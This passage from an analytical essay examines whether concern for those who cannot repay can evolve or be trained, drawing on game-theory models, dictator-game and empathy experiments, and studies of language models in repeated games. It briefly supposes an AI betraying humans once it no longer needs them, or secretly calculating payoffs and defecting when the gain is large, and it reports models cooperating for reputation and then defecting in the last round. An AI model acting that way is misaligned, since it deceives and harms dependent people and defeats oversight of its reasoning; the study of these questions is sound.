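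Cooperation gives A a payoff of a. Defection gives A more, either c_l or c_h depending on the temptation, and harms B. Hoffman and colleagues assume that the harm is serious enough for B to prefer no relationship at all to one with somebody who cooperates only when the temptation is low. If B leaves whenever A looks, A can do no better than to cooperate without looking as long as

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_l p + c_h(1 − p)

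The left side is what the whole relationship is worth to A, and the right side is the average temptation. If B leaves only when A defects, A can look without losing B, and will keep cooperating only if a/(1 − w) is at least c_h, the largest temptation.

Suppose a is 1 and w is 0.9, so the relationship is worth 10. Nine temptations in ten are worth 4 and the tenth is worth 30. The average is 6.6, which is less than 10, so A cooperates without looking. If A looked, A would defect on seeing 30. Because A refuses to look, B can rely on A even in the round when A would gain most from defecting.

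Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that learn or evolve by copying successful strategies, starting from 10,000 random mixtures for each of 50 values of a. Cooperation without looking and constant defection each emerged in many runs. Constant defection is an equilibrium at every value of a.

They take the model to show that "authentic altruism" is possible. Someone who attends only to the good he does for others wins more trust, and on average that trust can be worth more than the sacrifices. This goes further than the mathematics, because A in the model merely doesn't open an envelope, which could equally come from habit, a rule or a sense of honour. Joe, who respects rights and cares for nobody, might never look either. Still, wholehearted concern is one of the simpler ways to stop attending to one's own sacrifices, so the model does give a reason why selection would favour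 it.

The experiments support the part about trust. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, let subjects choose whether to find out what cooperating would cost them. Those who cooperated without checking seemed more trustworthy to others, and they were in fact more trustworthy. But subjects were more likely to skip the check when others could observe how they decided, so some of them had apparently calculated that skipping it would help their reputation.

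Hoffman and colleagues extend the model to cases in which the envelope also contains the chance that the relationship will continue. Asking whether the other person could ever repay you then counts as looking, and a trustworthy partner doesn't ask. They cite an experiment in which subjects cooperated more with people who had helped a third party while believing that nobody could reward them for it. If observers respond this way, kindness to the helpless especially improves a person's reputation, because it is hard to explain by self-interest. Of the routes considered here, this one gives the most direct reason for concern to extend to beings who can never repay it, though it requires observers whose trust is worth having.

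A permanent shift in power still ends this kind of cooperation. Hoffman and colleagues' theory predicts that people won't fall out of love over a single temptation but may do so after a permanent change, such as one partner's unexpected success. In the numerical example, if high temptations come in three rounds out of ten instead of one, the average rises to 11.8 and A stops cooperating. An AI that no longer needed humans would face a permanent change of this kind.

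The model also assumes that B can tell when A looks. People give themselves away by hesitating or asking questions. If A could look unnoticed, it would cooperate when the temptation was 4 and betray B when it was 30, and would average about 20.5 from the relationship, twice what it would earn by not looking. If B gained 1 from each round of cooperation and lost 20 when betrayed, it would lose 5.8 on average. An AI that can work out the payoffs in a millisecond doesn't hesitate visibly, so its partners would have to monitor its reasoning to know whether it had looked.

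### Generosity under uncertainty

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) gives another explanation, which requires neither visible motives nor an audience. People can never be certain that they won't meet someone again. Refusing to help a stranger who turns out to be a neighbour can mean losing years of cooperation, while helping a stranger who never returns means losing one favour.

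In the simulations, 500 agents meet in pairs. Some pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once and others play it repeatedly. Each agent gets an imperfect cue about which game it is in, then either plays Tit-for-Tat or always defects. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and the simulations run for 10,000 generations. In one set, the agents form the most accurate beliefs their cues allow. They almost never cooperate at the start when they believe a game is one-shot, but how often they do so can evolve.

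Half of the games were one-shot in these runs, and cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 3.

| Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Average length of repeated games | Cooperation despite the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In a second set, agents always acted on their beliefs but evolved in how much evidence they needed to believe that a game would be repeated. They became so reluctant to conclude that a game was one-shot that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

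Delton and colleagues conclude that evolution may have made people generous even when they see no prospect of gain. In a reply to critics, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) call such a psychology "anything but Machiavellian". Evolution would have favoured generosity because it benefited generous people, even though they would not be generous for the sake of that benefit. The simulation can't test this step from instrumental cooperation to something like terminal concern, because its agents have no motives, only a probability of cooperating or a threshold for belief.

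A selfish calculator would behave much as they do. Suppose there is a 16% chance that a game will last 10 rounds. Cooperating means giving up 1 now, and each of the nine later rounds of mutual cooperation is worth 2. The expected return is 0.16 × 18, or 2.88, so the calculator would cooperate unless the chance of a repeated game fell below 1 in 18, about 5.6%. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, make the general point that the behaviour that evolves in this kind of model matches that of an unbiased rational agent. They also found that the generosity doesn't reliably evolve if agents can adjust as they learn how long a relationship will last. An agent that could predict encounters well enough to put the chance below 5.6%, or change its behaviour as soon as it learned more, would have no selfish reason to be generous.

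Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, objects that the simulated agents can choose between only two strategies. By the folk theorem, repeated games have a great many equilibria, and most strategies can be invaded by others. One rival to Tit-for-Tat defects in the first round and copies its partner after that. Zefferman reran the simulations with more strategies, keeping assumptions that favour cooperation, and found that one-shot cooperation could virtually disappear. He thinks people do better by learning their group's norms. If so, whether they spare a helpless stranger depends on those norms.

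Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that a simpler explanation is enough. You lose little by treating a man you meet at an airport well, even if you never see him again, and you could lose far more by wrongly assuming that you won't. This reasoning holds when most people reciprocate, which Zefferman says the model assumes. *Super-additive cooperation* also counts against the simpler explanation. It reports that repeated interaction doesn't reliably support cooperation when people can choose how much to help, not just whether to help, and that competition between groups doesn't reliably support it either.

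Helping a being that can never repay has no value in a self-interested calculation, however likely another meeting is, because there is no later cooperation to lose. Such a being would benefit only if evolution had produced a general motive to help that doesn't depend on whether the recipient can repay. Evolution may well have done so in people, since human ancestors could rarely be sure who would matter later, and a general motive was presumably simpler to evolve than accurate forecasting. An agent that was much better at forecasting might have evolved under the same pressures to rely on its forecasts instead.

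### Concern learned in training

Researchers can choose the pressures that artificial agents face. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), an early example from DeepMind, trained simulated agents in two five-player games. In Harvest, apples grow back only if players leave enough of them on nearby trees. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no reward. Agents that learn only from their own rewards typically strip the orchard in Harvest and wait for someone else to clean in Cleanup.

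Wang and colleagues added a second term to each agent's reward. A small neural network calculated it from what all five players had recently earned or could expect to earn. The added term resembles λ × the other's welfare, but evolution determined its form, so it could have become envy as easily as kindness. The agents learned how to act within each game, while the reward networks evolved more slowly over many games.

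Evolutionary theory predicts that concern won't evolve this way if agents meet at random, for the reason Okasha gives about altruists. Wang and colleagues therefore tried grouping cooperative agents together. They also tried having all five players in a game share one reward network. In this second approach, they selected the networks that choose actions according to each individual's earnings, and the reward networks according to the whole group's earnings. They report that this approach can resolve the dilemmas without hand-designed motives.

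These agents can be concerned only for fellow players, because only players' earnings enter the reward network. Selection for group earnings also favours concern only as far as it produces apples. If Harvest had included a sixth creature that could suffer but could neither pick apples nor tag players, nothing in the training would have favoured sparing it. The agents also could not alter their own reward networks, so we cannot tell whether they would keep their motives if they understood them.

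Later researchers have used similar methods on language models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one of several moral rewards. One penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Another was the sum of both players' payoffs, equivalent to a λ of 1. They found that some of the strategies the model learned carried over to other simple two-player games, and that the training could undo a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

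That is evidence of generalisation from one game to another in which the partner always has a move, so it is weak evidence about partners who have none. Of the two rewards, the penalty protects only those who have just cooperated, so it would do nothing for a being that never gets a turn, whereas the sum of payoffs counts anyone whose payoff the trainer includes. Developers can reward an AI for treating the helpless well from the start, rather than waiting for concern to emerge from reciprocity. Paul Christiano and Nate Soares disagree about, among other things, whether that would leave a powerful AI with any concern for humans. Later training with a different reward could also undo a kind strategy, just as training undid the model's selfish one.

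## What people do when the other person cannot respond

Natural selection and the value of a good reputation could have left people with some concern for those who can never repay them. Experimenters test this by removing the selfish reasons for generosity one at a time and measuring how much generosity remains. Glaucon's story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, is a thought experiment of the same kind.

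### Without the power to refuse

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum such as $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The *dictator game* is the same except that the responder cannot reject the split.

Generous offers in the ultimatum game are weak evidence of kindness. In some experiments, responders rejected offers of 30% or less at least half the time. A proposer who offered $3 out of $10 could then expect to keep at most $3.50 on average, but would keep $5 by offering an equal split that the responder was sure to accept. Even a proposer who cared nothing for the responder might therefore offer half.

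Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the two games with real money. Dictators gave significantly less than proposers in the ultimatum game, even when the sum was doubled, so a taste for fairness can't fully explain the proposers' offers. More than half of the dictators still gave something. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, cites Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the money.

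These gifts are hard to explain with a fixed λ. Giving away a dollar costs the dictator a dollar and brings the recipient a dollar, so a dictator would give nothing if λ is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. A dictator who gives $2 or $3 may think the recipient's first few dollars matter more than their own last few. But they may also just have an idea of what a decent person gives in this situation.

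### Without an audience

In the early dictator games, the players didn't know who their partners were, but the experimenter knew what everyone had given. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991), Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and colleagues suspected that students gave money to avoid looking greedy, or in the hope of being invited to another experiment.

They designed a "double-blind" version to rule this out. Fourteen students in one room each received an unmarked envelope. Twelve envelopes each contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two each contained 20 blank slips. Each student opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, pocketed ten pieces of paper and sealed the other ten in the envelope for someone in another room. All the envelopes felt equally thick. A recipient who found only blank slips couldn't tell whether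 the sender had ever had any money.

| Game with $10 | Who can refuse or judge | Share giving $4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Responder and experimenter | more than 85% |
| Dictator | Experimenter | about 20% |
| Dictator who earned the role in a quiz and set a price as a "seller" | Experimenter | 4% |
| Double-blind dictator | Nobody | at most 11% |

Of the 36 double-blind dictators who had money to give, two-thirds gave nothing and most of the others gave $1. Two gave half and one gave $9. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games depends overwhelmingly on what others will know.

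Evolutionary psychologists, including John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, distinguish *monitored regard*, the weight someone gives to another's welfare when the other person can find out and respond, from *intrinsic regard*, the weight they give it when the other person can't. Intrinsic regard is close to terminal concern, but someone can have the first without the second. For example, their regard for an absent friend might fade once the friend stopped being useful.

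However, the cardboard box procedure did more than remove monitoring. The envelopes of blank slips gave every dictator an excuse for giving nothing, and the elaborate secrecy may have suggested that the experimenters expected people to keep the money. People can also give little without secrecy. The experimenter knew what the quiz winners gave, yet they made even fewer large gifts, apparently because they felt entitled to the money. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) notes that people in a later double-blind study still shared the money about 40% of the time. When Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn their money by answering quiz questions, giving almost disappeared.

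Even in a double-blind experiment, people know that someone is studying them. Winking and Mizer, in an abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, describe giving people a believable windfall and a chance to share it with a stranger, without telling them it was an experiment. Nobody shared it. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* reports a result of none out of 60 for what appears to be the same study, but warns against making too much of one study of one population. The result shows that people don't normally split a windfall with a bystander, but not whether they would have let the bystander come to harm.

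### With the option to take

A stronger party can often take what the weaker one already has, which the standard dictator game doesn't allow. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to keep or share. In some versions, the dictator could also take money from the other player. In the last version, both players first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity.

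| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Recipient's average total, out of $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $5.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.52 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $4.00 |

Adding the option to take $1 from the recipient halved the share of dictators who gave anything. Someone who gives $1 because they care about the recipient could already have kept that dollar, so the new option shouldn't change their choice unless they would rather take than give. When dictators could take up to $5, at least half took $4.50 or more.

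List suggests that people infer the norm from their options. If the meanest thing you can do is give nothing, you have to give something to avoid looking selfish, even to yourself. But leaving the other person's money alone already seems decent if you could have taken $5. Dictators in earlier games may therefore have given money in order to think well of themselves.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, likewise found that letting people take a partner's money could reverse their generosity. Engel's meta-analysis had found that this option had no significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated his analysis, traced that result to how he had coded the take-option experiments, and found that the option significantly reduced giving.

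The version with earned money is more encouraging for the weaker party. Two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took money. But Schmidtz's Joe would also have left the money alone, out of respect for rights rather than concern for the other person. That respect protects people only when they have something he regards as theirs.

Initial ownership of the money affects how much dictators leave recipients, even when nobody has earned it. In a *taking game*, all the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take, so the possible outcomes are the same as in a dictator game. Flage combined 39 experiments with more than 7,000 decisions and found that dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money in taking games and 27.5% in dictator games. In one experiment he describes, most dictators chose to play a giving game rather than a taking game with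 identical payoffs, and they were willing to give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking.

A recipient who ends up with $3 is equally well off whether the dictator gave him $3 or took $7 of his $10. Dictators who treat the two differently must care about something besides his welfare, such as not being a thief. That scruple helps weak recipients, but it gains them only about 8% of the money on average, and dictators in taking games still took nearly two-thirds.

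### When the weaker side moves first

Recipients in these games can't do anything to protect themselves. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, studied unequal power in groups that share a fund, which players build up in some games and draw down in others. A "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others did. A "king" does too, and can also take what the others left in the fund.

Suppose three people each put $10 into a fund that triples the money and divides it equally among the three of them and the king. If the king leaves the $90 alone, everyone gets $22.50. If he takes it all, he gains $67.50 and the others lose the same amount between them, so he takes it unless his λ is at least 1. If the other three expect this, they will put in nothing, and the fund will not produce the extra $60.

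Nobody moves after the king, so the amount he leaves is a sign of his restraint. The others put in more when they expect more restraint from him. If they put in little, he has little to take, which is how the villagers in Leeson's study protected themselves from caravans. A king can therefore do badly merely because the others fear that he is indifferent. Researchers have since given language models the king's role.

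### Watching someone in pain

The dictator games test whether people will give money to a stranger who may not need it. The psychologist Daniel Batson instead studied people who saw someone suffer. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?*, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) had 44 women students watch another young woman, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks. Each student then had the chance to take the remaining shocks herself.

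The experimenters varied how much empathy the students felt for Elaine. They also varied how easily the students could escape. Some believed that if they refused to swap places, they would have to watch Elaine receive more shocks. Others believed they wouldn't have to watch any more. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* gives the share who agreed to take her place:

| | Had to keep watching | Could stop watching |
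|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | just over 60% | 18% |
| High empathy | 82% | 91% |

If someone helps only to end her own distress at watching Elaine suffer, we would expect her to stop helping when she can leave, since leaving is less painful than taking the shocks herself. Most of the low-empathy students did stop helping when they could leave. The high-empathy students helped at least as often when they could leave as when they couldn't, which is what we would expect if they wanted Elaine's suffering to end. *Altruism: Myth or Reality?* reports that researchers have run more than half a dozen experiments like this, and that low-empathy subjects consistently helped less when escape was easy.

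But a student who left the room would still remember what was happening there. If she felt for Elaine, she may have expected to feel guilty about leaving. She may have been sad and hoped that helping would cheer her up, or looked forward to sharing Elaine's relief. Some psychologists have also proposed that empathy makes people feel less separate from the other person, so that helping her feels like helping themselves. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defend the view that empathy produces a desire whose ultimate goal is the other's benefit.

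Offering each student a pill that made her forget Elaine and feel fine could separate these explanations. Someone who wanted only to avoid guilt would take the pill and leave without helping her. Because no such pill exists, guilt protects Elaine almost as well as concern would. It would protect her much less from an agent that could edit its own feelings.

The experiment is also some of the best evidence here that concern can be strong. If the shocks hurt both women equally, taking Elaine's place requires a λ of at least 1. It is unlikely that nine in ten students valued every stranger's welfare as highly as their own, so empathy probably raised their λ for the one person they were watching. Concern that depends on empathy is unreliable protection, because the experimenters could raise or lower the empathy. When it was low and the students could leave, fewer than one in five helped.

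Batson made it easy to walk away, but the experimenters knew who had volunteered, so participants may have helped partly because they were being observed. Elizabeth Hoffman's group prevented the experimenters from knowing what each dictator gave, but the recipients in that study were not in distress.

### Weak concern and expensive tests

The money experiments are strong evidence against the idea that most people value a stranger's welfare as much as their own, but much weaker evidence about whether people value it at all. In a dictator game, each dollar one player gains is a dollar the other loses. A student who values a stranger's dollar at 20 cents (λ = 0.2) would therefore keep all her money, and would take all of the recipient's if she could, just like a student who doesn't value the stranger's welfare at all (λ = 0). But unlike that student, she would pay $1 to save the stranger from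 losing more than $5.

The few students who cooperated in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma had to make a similarly large sacrifice. To detect weak concern, an experiment has to let people do a great deal of good with very little sacrifice and nobody watching. It would also have to rule out the possibility that people are following a norm of helping when it requires little of them. Such norms are common, and someone who follows one in secret may save the same person that a caring stranger would. List's students show how easily people can abandon a norm, since one extra option on the form was enough to stop about half of the expected givers from giving.

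## Language models in repeated games with a known last round

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma at New York University, hardly any of the experienced students cooperated in the last round. Researchers have since given similar tests to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

A player can't lose future cooperation by defecting in the last round, so knowing that the round is the last removes only that motive for cooperating. A model that still cooperates may care about its partner, follow a rule of fair play, act out of habit or want to please whoever reads its answer. It may also have overlooked that the game is ending.

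### Three patterns in round ten

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games over 51,906 trials. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players pay into a common pot. The prompt included the number of rounds the model would play with the same partner, usually ten, and a list of every earlier move. The options had neutral names, such as J and F.

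Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played against one another and against fixed strategies such as Tit-for-Tat. Nine stronger models played only against the fixed strategies, and only once for each combination of game and strategy.

Across the ten cooperation games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition, so the gap probably doesn't come from some models failing to understand the rules. The table shows how often seven of the models cooperated.

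| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% | 92% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% | 63% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% | 72% | 1.5% |
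| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |

Affonso sees three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 and a few related models cooperate in more than half of last rounds, compared with the 10 to 20% he gives as the usual rate for people. Google's Gemini 3 models cooperate earlier in the game but stop at the end, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round 10. GPT-5 Nano defects from the start.

The second pattern resembles the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a calculating player imitates a cooperator until the game is nearly over. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning fits this, often referring to trust and reputation up to round 9 and then shifting to strategy and defection in round 10.

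The companies don't divide as neatly as Affonso's abstract suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro. The samples are also small. The figure for Opus 4.6 matches 41 games out of 72, so its true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 68%. (One of the methods notes gives far smaller samples, which don't fit the published percentages.) But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between Opus 4.6's 41 out of 72 and Gemini 3 Pro's 0 out of 61.

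The models also faced different partners. Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds that preceded one of its moves, and GPT-5 Nano's in 31%. The models partly caused this difference themselves, since Tit-for-Tat copies the other player's previous move. The last two columns account for the difference, and they still show a gap between the models. After a partner cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

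### From one version to the next

Cooperation changed greatly between generations of the same product line. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

OpenAI's decline was eightfold between the Mini models. Affonso describes it as 33-fold, but he compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger models did not follow these trends. Cooperation rose from 23.0% in GPT-5.3 to 48.4% in GPT-5.4, and fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

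Someone who tested one version would therefore have learned little about the next. The study's newest models are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its figures may not hold for their successors.

### Is cooperation in the last round a sign of concern?

Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for the Claude models that still cooperate in round 10. Even if he is right, valuing cooperation is different from valuing the partner's welfare.

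His own figures count against a fixed concern for the partner's payoff. With the standard payoffs, cooperating in a single round takes a λ above 2/3 against a cooperator but only above 1/4 against a defector, so moderate concern would benefit defectors first. Opus 4.6 did the opposite, cooperating after 93% of its partners' cooperative moves and only 5% of their defections. (The order reverses only in the mildest of the four versions of the dilemma, where helping a defector is more expensive.)

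Those two rates cover the whole game. In early rounds, a player who cared about its partner might still punish a defection to restore cooperation, but in round 10 that reason is gone. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. It would have cooperated at that rate if 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9 and it had responded to them exactly as before. The simplest description is that it reciprocates in every round, including the last.

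A weaker partner who has just cooperated can count on a reciprocator to cooperate even in the last round, but can't count on Gemini 3 Pro to do so. Hume's powerless creatures can't make any move, however, so a reciprocator has no cooperation to return.

Affonso concedes that the Claude models may not apply backward induction. That could explain why they cooperate in the first nine rounds, but defecting in round 10 doesn't require backward induction. It only requires recognizing that no round follows and that defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. A model as capable as Opus 4.6 could surely work this out if asked, so it seems more likely that the models don't usually do this reasoning than that they can't.

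Training may have produced such a habit. Developers reward models for answers that people find fair and helpful, and the Claude models' reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as the reasoning of other companies' models did. Affonso attributes the difference to Anthropic's use of "constitutional AI", in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles, but he acknowledges that his data can't identify the cause. Learned politeness could be a real value or only a way of talking, and the two would look the same in a ten-round game.

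The models may also have recognised the game. Calling the options J and F hides their names, but payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear in many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model that recognised them might recall the success of Tit-for-Tat in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, or it might recall the proof that rational players defect at the end. Recognition could therefore produce either the Claude pattern or the Gemini pattern, and we could learn little from either about how the model acts in situations it hasn't read about.

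It is also unclear what goal the models were pursuing, because Affonso's sample prompt lists the points for each outcome without telling the model to maximise its own. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that the goal affects cooperation. When Google's Gemini was told to maximise its profit in the current round only, it settled into the selfish equilibrium. When it was told to maximise its total profit over ten rounds and given an explanation of how cooperation could help, it cooperated.

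Finally, the points were worth nothing. A student who cooperates in the last round gives up money so that a real partner gets more, but Opus 4.6 gave up points to a script, so it sacrificed nothing of value. Gemini 3 Pro's defection also harmed no one, so it doesn't show indifference to others, any more than capturing a friend's queen at chess shows indifference to the friend.

If we nevertheless treat the points as real payoffs, the games differ in how much a player gives up to help the others. In the game where helping takes the least sacrifice, each token that a player puts in the pot returns 0.8 tokens to each of the four players. The contributor loses 0.2 tokens and the other three gain 2.4 between them, so any λ above 1/12 is enough to make contributing worthwhile. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round average of zero implies that it didn't cooperate even in this game, which would put its λ at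 no more than 1/12. The published last-round figures average all the games together, so we would need a separate figure for each game to tell whether Opus 4.6 cooperates more when helping takes less sacrifice, as an agent with weak concern for others would.

### Changing what the model expects

A single last round shows what a model does when cooperation no longer pays. Comparing it with a game that might continue shows whether the future made any difference. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run on people. Some players knew exactly how many rounds they would play. Others knew only the chance that each round would be followed by another, which the experimenter set so that the average length was the same. The people cooperated as follows:

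| Average number of rounds | Length known | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% |

With the payoffs in this experiment, self-interested players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.54. People cooperated more than a quarter of the time when that chance was 0.5, so they took future rounds into account without calculating exactly.

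Zheng and colleagues tested six models that are now old: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. As a group, they also cooperated more when the game might continue, but they adjusted less than people did when conditions changed.

Some models do not cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave five small open models either one partner for 100 rounds or a changing series of partners. People in an earlier experiment had cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners. This is weak evidence, because the prompt asked the models to act as a human with limited ability to calculate and there seems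 to have been only one run per condition, but it suggests that high cooperation can be a default that depends little on the partner or on future rounds.

### Gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reputation can replace direct repayment. One agent could give up some of its payoff so that another gained more than it lost, and no pair met twice. In some versions, the recipient could then post a public message about the donor. In theory, self-interested agents should give only if recipients can post these messages and the game has no known end.

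The table shows how often agents gave when their prompt described the game as endless. The first four agents are reasoning models, which Zhu and colleagues distinguish from ordinary chat models.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
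| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

When the agents knew the game would end, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models often gave. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely and that chat models often cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. The claim about chat models is too broad for the endless game, where two of the four gave nothing without gossip.

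Each agent in the "endless" game made only four decisions about giving, so the agents' behaviour changed because of what the prompt said about the future, not because they had experienced a long game. When the experimenters added an agent that never gave, the others helped it less and less as gossip about its behaviour spread.

These results are good evidence that models can cooperate instrumentally and stop when cooperation no longer benefits them. But they are poor evidence that the models lack concern for others, because the prompt told every agent to pursue its own long-term payoff, so a reasoning model that gave nothing was following its instructions. The risk for a weaker party is that a selfish agent that reasons better would make its cooperation depend more on incentives, and would stop cooperating sooner once those incentives ended.

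### Trust that lasts until round nine

Yao and colleagues also measured something very close to λ during a game. Two Gemini agents acted as producers who each chose how much to sell, and every extra unit lowered the price for both. If each maximized only its own profit, each would sell 5 units and earn 25. If both sold only 3.75 units, each would earn about 28. Yao and colleagues used the quantities an agent chose to calculate the weight it seemed to give to the other's profit.

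| Stage of the game | Apparent weight on the other's profit |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 |
| Round 5 | 1.0 |
| Round 9 | 0.6 |
| Last round | 0 |

Someone who had watched only round 5 would have concluded that each agent valued the other's profit as highly as its own. "Instrumental cooperation" is a better name for this pattern than Yao and colleagues' description of it as altruism that fades as the end approaches, because the weight an agent truly gives to another's welfare shouldn't depend on how many rounds are left. The rise and fall shows why fitting λ to behaviour in the middle of a repeated game can't measure concern.

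When the experimenters made one agent's opponent overproduce in round 6, the apparent weight immediately dropped to zero, then returned to 1 after the opponent made a large concession in the next round. When they gave one producer a much higher value per unit sold, the agents abruptly stopped accommodating each other altogether.

The study describes only a few runs, but its result agrees with Affonso's. Yao and colleagues say they used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Affonso also found that this model never cooperated in the last round.

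### Memory can erode cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer memory often made language models cooperate less, although in theory remembering past moves helps patient players to cooperate. They had seven open models play copies of themselves in four games. The models were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and they were shown between 0 and 80 earlier rounds.

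In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with two earlier rounds visible, but in only 21% with 80 visible. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more regardless of how much history was visible.

The content of the history caused much of the decline in cooperation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long one in which everyone had cooperated, cooperation largely recovered. A single defection can provoke retaliation, which stays in the prompt for dozens of rounds and can lead to more. Telling the models to answer without reasoning first often reduced the decline.

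Liu and colleagues also trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from one game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. Almost all the examples had ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to reason about the long term.

These games had no known last round, but they suggest another explanation for how models play one. After reading a prompt that lists nine rounds of mutual cooperation, a model may cooperate in the tenth just to continue the pattern. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same last round with different invented histories, or with none. If a model cooperates only after a cooperative history, it may be reciprocating or continuing the text, but it isn't acting on a fixed concern for its partner.

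### An endpoint the models never saw

A study of how players act in the last round works only if they know which round is last. In the first version of their audit, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared the models' steady cooperation with the prediction that rational players who know the final round will always defect. But the prompt gave only the number of the current round, so the models may have had a selfish reason to keep cooperating. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later caught the mistake themselves and withdrew the comparison.

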